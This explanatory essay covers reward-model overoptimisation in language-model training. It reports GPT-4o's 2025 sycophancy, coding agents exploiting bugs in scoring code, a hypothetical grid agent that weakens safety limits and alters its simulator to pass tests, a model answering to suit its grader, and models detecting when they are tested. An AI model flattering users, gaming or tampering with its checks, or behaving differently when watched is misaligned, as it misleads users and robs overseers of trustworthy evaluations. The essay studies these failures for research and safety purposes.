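No program can reliably check whether a summary is good or advice is helpful, so developers often ask people. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns from examples of good answers. It then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people choose the one they prefer in each pair. From these choices, developers train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual assumption is that

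P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

If answer 1 scores one point higher than the other answer, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. If it scores two points higher, the prediction is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

In the last step, developers train the language model to write answers that score well. They usually maximise

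average score − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty is there because the reward model has seen few answers unlike the starting model's, and its scores for unfamiliar answers may be wrong.

A reward model can also learn to favour features that have little to do with quality. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), it had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. Training a language model on those scores encourages it to apologise constantly.

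### How far to optimise a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of continuing this training. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored its answers with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

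The researchers used two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If D is the square root of KL, the gold score R follows

best-of-n: R = D(α − βD)

reinforcement learning: R = D(α − β log D)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it shrinks (this β is not the penalty weight). For best-of-n, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks at D = α/(2β). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2.

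| Answers to choose from | D | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |

In the earlier example of email subject lines, the winner's true quality kept rising with the number of candidates because the noise was normally distributed. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise alone can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

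Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't raise the gold score the model reached at a given distance from its starting point.

These curves describe models from the GPT-3 generation. They also don't capture any difference between what people choose and what they need, because the gold model's score was correct by definition. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate the reward.

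Rafailov and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in methods that train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. When the limit on KL was loose, performance often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined. The smallest of three models deteriorated soonest. Models trained this way tend to write longer and longer answers, but correcting for length didn't solve the problem.

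Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL. Developers should therefore raise K only as fast as log M. Beyond that point, the extra optimisation can't improve the answers and may make them worse. More data also brings slow returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

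Aouad and colleagues tested this law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two formulas. It does rule out gains proportional to the amount of data or to its square root. They have not yet tested the law with human judges.

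Collecting new comparisons during training also helps. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that retraining the reward model k times adds βD log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes later research on repeated retraining that shows the same pattern.

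### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for example whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI does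 not estimate the effect of the ratings separately.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the few users who tried the new model in a randomised comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

That comparison couldn't have caught the problem reliably because it measured ratings, preferences between answers and usage. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. Judging the subscription service's emails by activity instead of renewals would be the same mistake. Randomisation shows what caused a change in the recorded outcome, but it doesn't help if the wrong outcome was recorded.

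OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

### Exploiting tests and scoring rules

Besides flattering the person who gives a score, agents that write code can sometimes raise it by exploiting the program that calculates it, which is a form of reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the task instead of solving it. METR found that the models could tell that users wouldn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked, so a misunderstanding of the task doesn't explain the behaviour.

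*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) evaluates coding agents with two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, which checks each feature of a program separately. The second set is hidden and checks the same features in combination, as a real user would use them. Every leading agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, but the agents did worse on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps between the two scores. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking. Some of it may come from ordinary mistakes, since combining features is harder than building them one at a time. This could explain why the gap was larger for smaller models.

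*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counted exploits directly and found them in 0% to 13.9% of attempts, depending on the model. Two models with no recorded exploits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, completed 86.2% and 88.5% of the tasks, so a model can be capable without exploiting the scoring. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents often cheat on automated tests and sometimes ignore instructions not to. MIRI campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it may pay more attention to alarming cases.

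The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). The US standards agency NIST advises evaluators to make sure that their scoring measures what they intend and is hard to game, especially when an agent can run code or use the internet.

### Rewarding steps or final answers

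Developers can reward a model for its final answer or for each step of its reasoning, which is an intermediate outcome. Final answers are easy to check in mathematics, but a wrong one doesn't show which step caused it. If solutions have ten steps and each step has a 95% chance of being right, about 40% of solutions will contain an error. A right answer can also follow from faulty reasoning, which the reward then encourages.

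Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that feedback on each reasoning step and feedback on only the final answer led to similar rates of correct final answers. However, reliable reasoning required step feedback or a reward model that imitated it. Lightman and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used reward models to choose among many candidate solutions to harder competition problems. A reward model trained on step labels chose correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers. The results may differ because the problems were harder or because the reward model was used differently.

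A model can collect step rewards without getting closer to the answer. If every valid step earns a point, a solution padded with twenty trivial steps scores higher than a good one with five steps. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2025) instead proposes rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Suppose this chance starts at 30% and three steps take it to 50%, 50% and 100%. The steps earn 20, 0 and 50 points, and the total stays at 70 however many useless steps the model adds. Like an effect model, this method targets the change a step makes. However, the chances are estimates, and a model under enough training pressure can learn to exploit their errors.

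According to Vasudev and colleagues, developers commonly use step-scoring models to guide a search or rank finished attempts. OpenAI's 2025 description of ChatGPT's training mentions scores for whole responses. For coding agents, automated tests are a natural final check, but SpecBench shows that passing the visible tests is only a proxy for working software.

### A theorem about very capable agents

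Most known cases of reward hacking have done little damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this could change as agents become more capable. Their theorem is about objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about.

Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. The first is an untrained agent, which knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes. A robot, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is an extremely capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal unrelated to its designer's wishes and rearranges the world to achieve it. They expect the second to be far worse, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety level, v, between the two.

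To stay at or above v, the proxy must contain at least this much information about what the designer wants:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here q is slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. An agent has some chance of achieving each outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and a is the highest of these averages. When a is small, the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

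If v is 0.5, q is 0.001 and a is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of human feedback but not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much higher, because describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities, so we can't use the theorem to tell how close any real system is to the limit.

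It also depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The designer fixes the objective in advance and never updates it.
- Which outcomes the agent can achieve is unrelated to how good they are.
- The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another.

The last assumption is hard to accept for reward models, which are meant to generalise from examples. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if a group were as broad as "the power grid keeps running and little else changes", a capable agent could nearly always achieve some outcome in it. Then *a* would be close to 1, and the requirement would be much smaller.

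They also prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy with very little information gives better results than the untrained agent if the agent's optimisation is weak enough. This agrees with the curves for reward models, where moderate optimisation improved the answers. The other remedy they suggest is to keep updating the objective as people see what the agent does.

Developers usually stop training a model before they release it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly maximising a reward when people use it, and they leave open when it would be safe. Their theorem is therefore a warning about agents that developers might build, not a prediction about what current models will do.

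### Where the comparison with churn breaks down

A firm that targets customers by churn risk and a developer who trains on a reward model both select for high values of a measurable proxy instead of what they want, and the cases they select can turn out worse than expected. AI agents also raise three problems that an ordinary churn model doesn't.

An agent may be able to change the measurement. A churn model can't edit the cancellation records. Retention staff can falsify them, but the firm can audit the staff separately from the model. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. It could loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count and test results would improve while the grid became more dangerous. A developer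 therefore has to keep some of the measurement out of the agent's reach, as Zhao and colleagues did with their hidden tests.

A trained system may also pursue something other than its reward. A churn score affects customers only through the rule the firm applies to it, whereas an agent chooses its own actions. Training makes an agent more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well, but different motives can produce the same behaviour. An agent may give honest answers during training because it values honesty or because it has worked out that the grader rewards honesty, and observers can't tell which until the grader changes.

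The journalist 钟 (2026), in *你的AI在干活还是在刷分*, describes an OpenAI study of how much a model acts on its beliefs about its grader. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents stating that the grader preferred a certain coding style, and another copy on documents stating the opposite. They measured the effect of these beliefs by how much the two copies' code differed, and the difference grew during reinforcement learning. A similar comparison between users' and developers' wishes showed almost no change, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number and the model answered 4, because leftover data in its environment indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. These versions of the model hadn't yet had any safety training, so the results don't show how a released model would behave.

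Randomised trials are also less informative about AI agents in some of the cases that matter most, partly because serious failures may be very rare. By the formula used earlier for pilots, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 takes about 640,000 tasks in each arm, and somebody has to notice every failure.

The system may also detect that it is being tested. In the training runs that 钟 describes, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of tasks unless it detects a test, and it detects nine tests out of ten. Testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, and running more tests will make that estimate more precise but no closer to 2%. The low cheating rates measured in the newest models apply to ordinary use only if the models behave the same way outside the tests.

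Developers can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of real work, where the agent has less reason to suspect a test, and by examining the model at several points during training. For failures that are common and easy to check, such as a wrong answer or an unfinished task, developers can still use the method from retention campaigns, which is to run the agent with and without the intervention and count the recoveries and disruptions.
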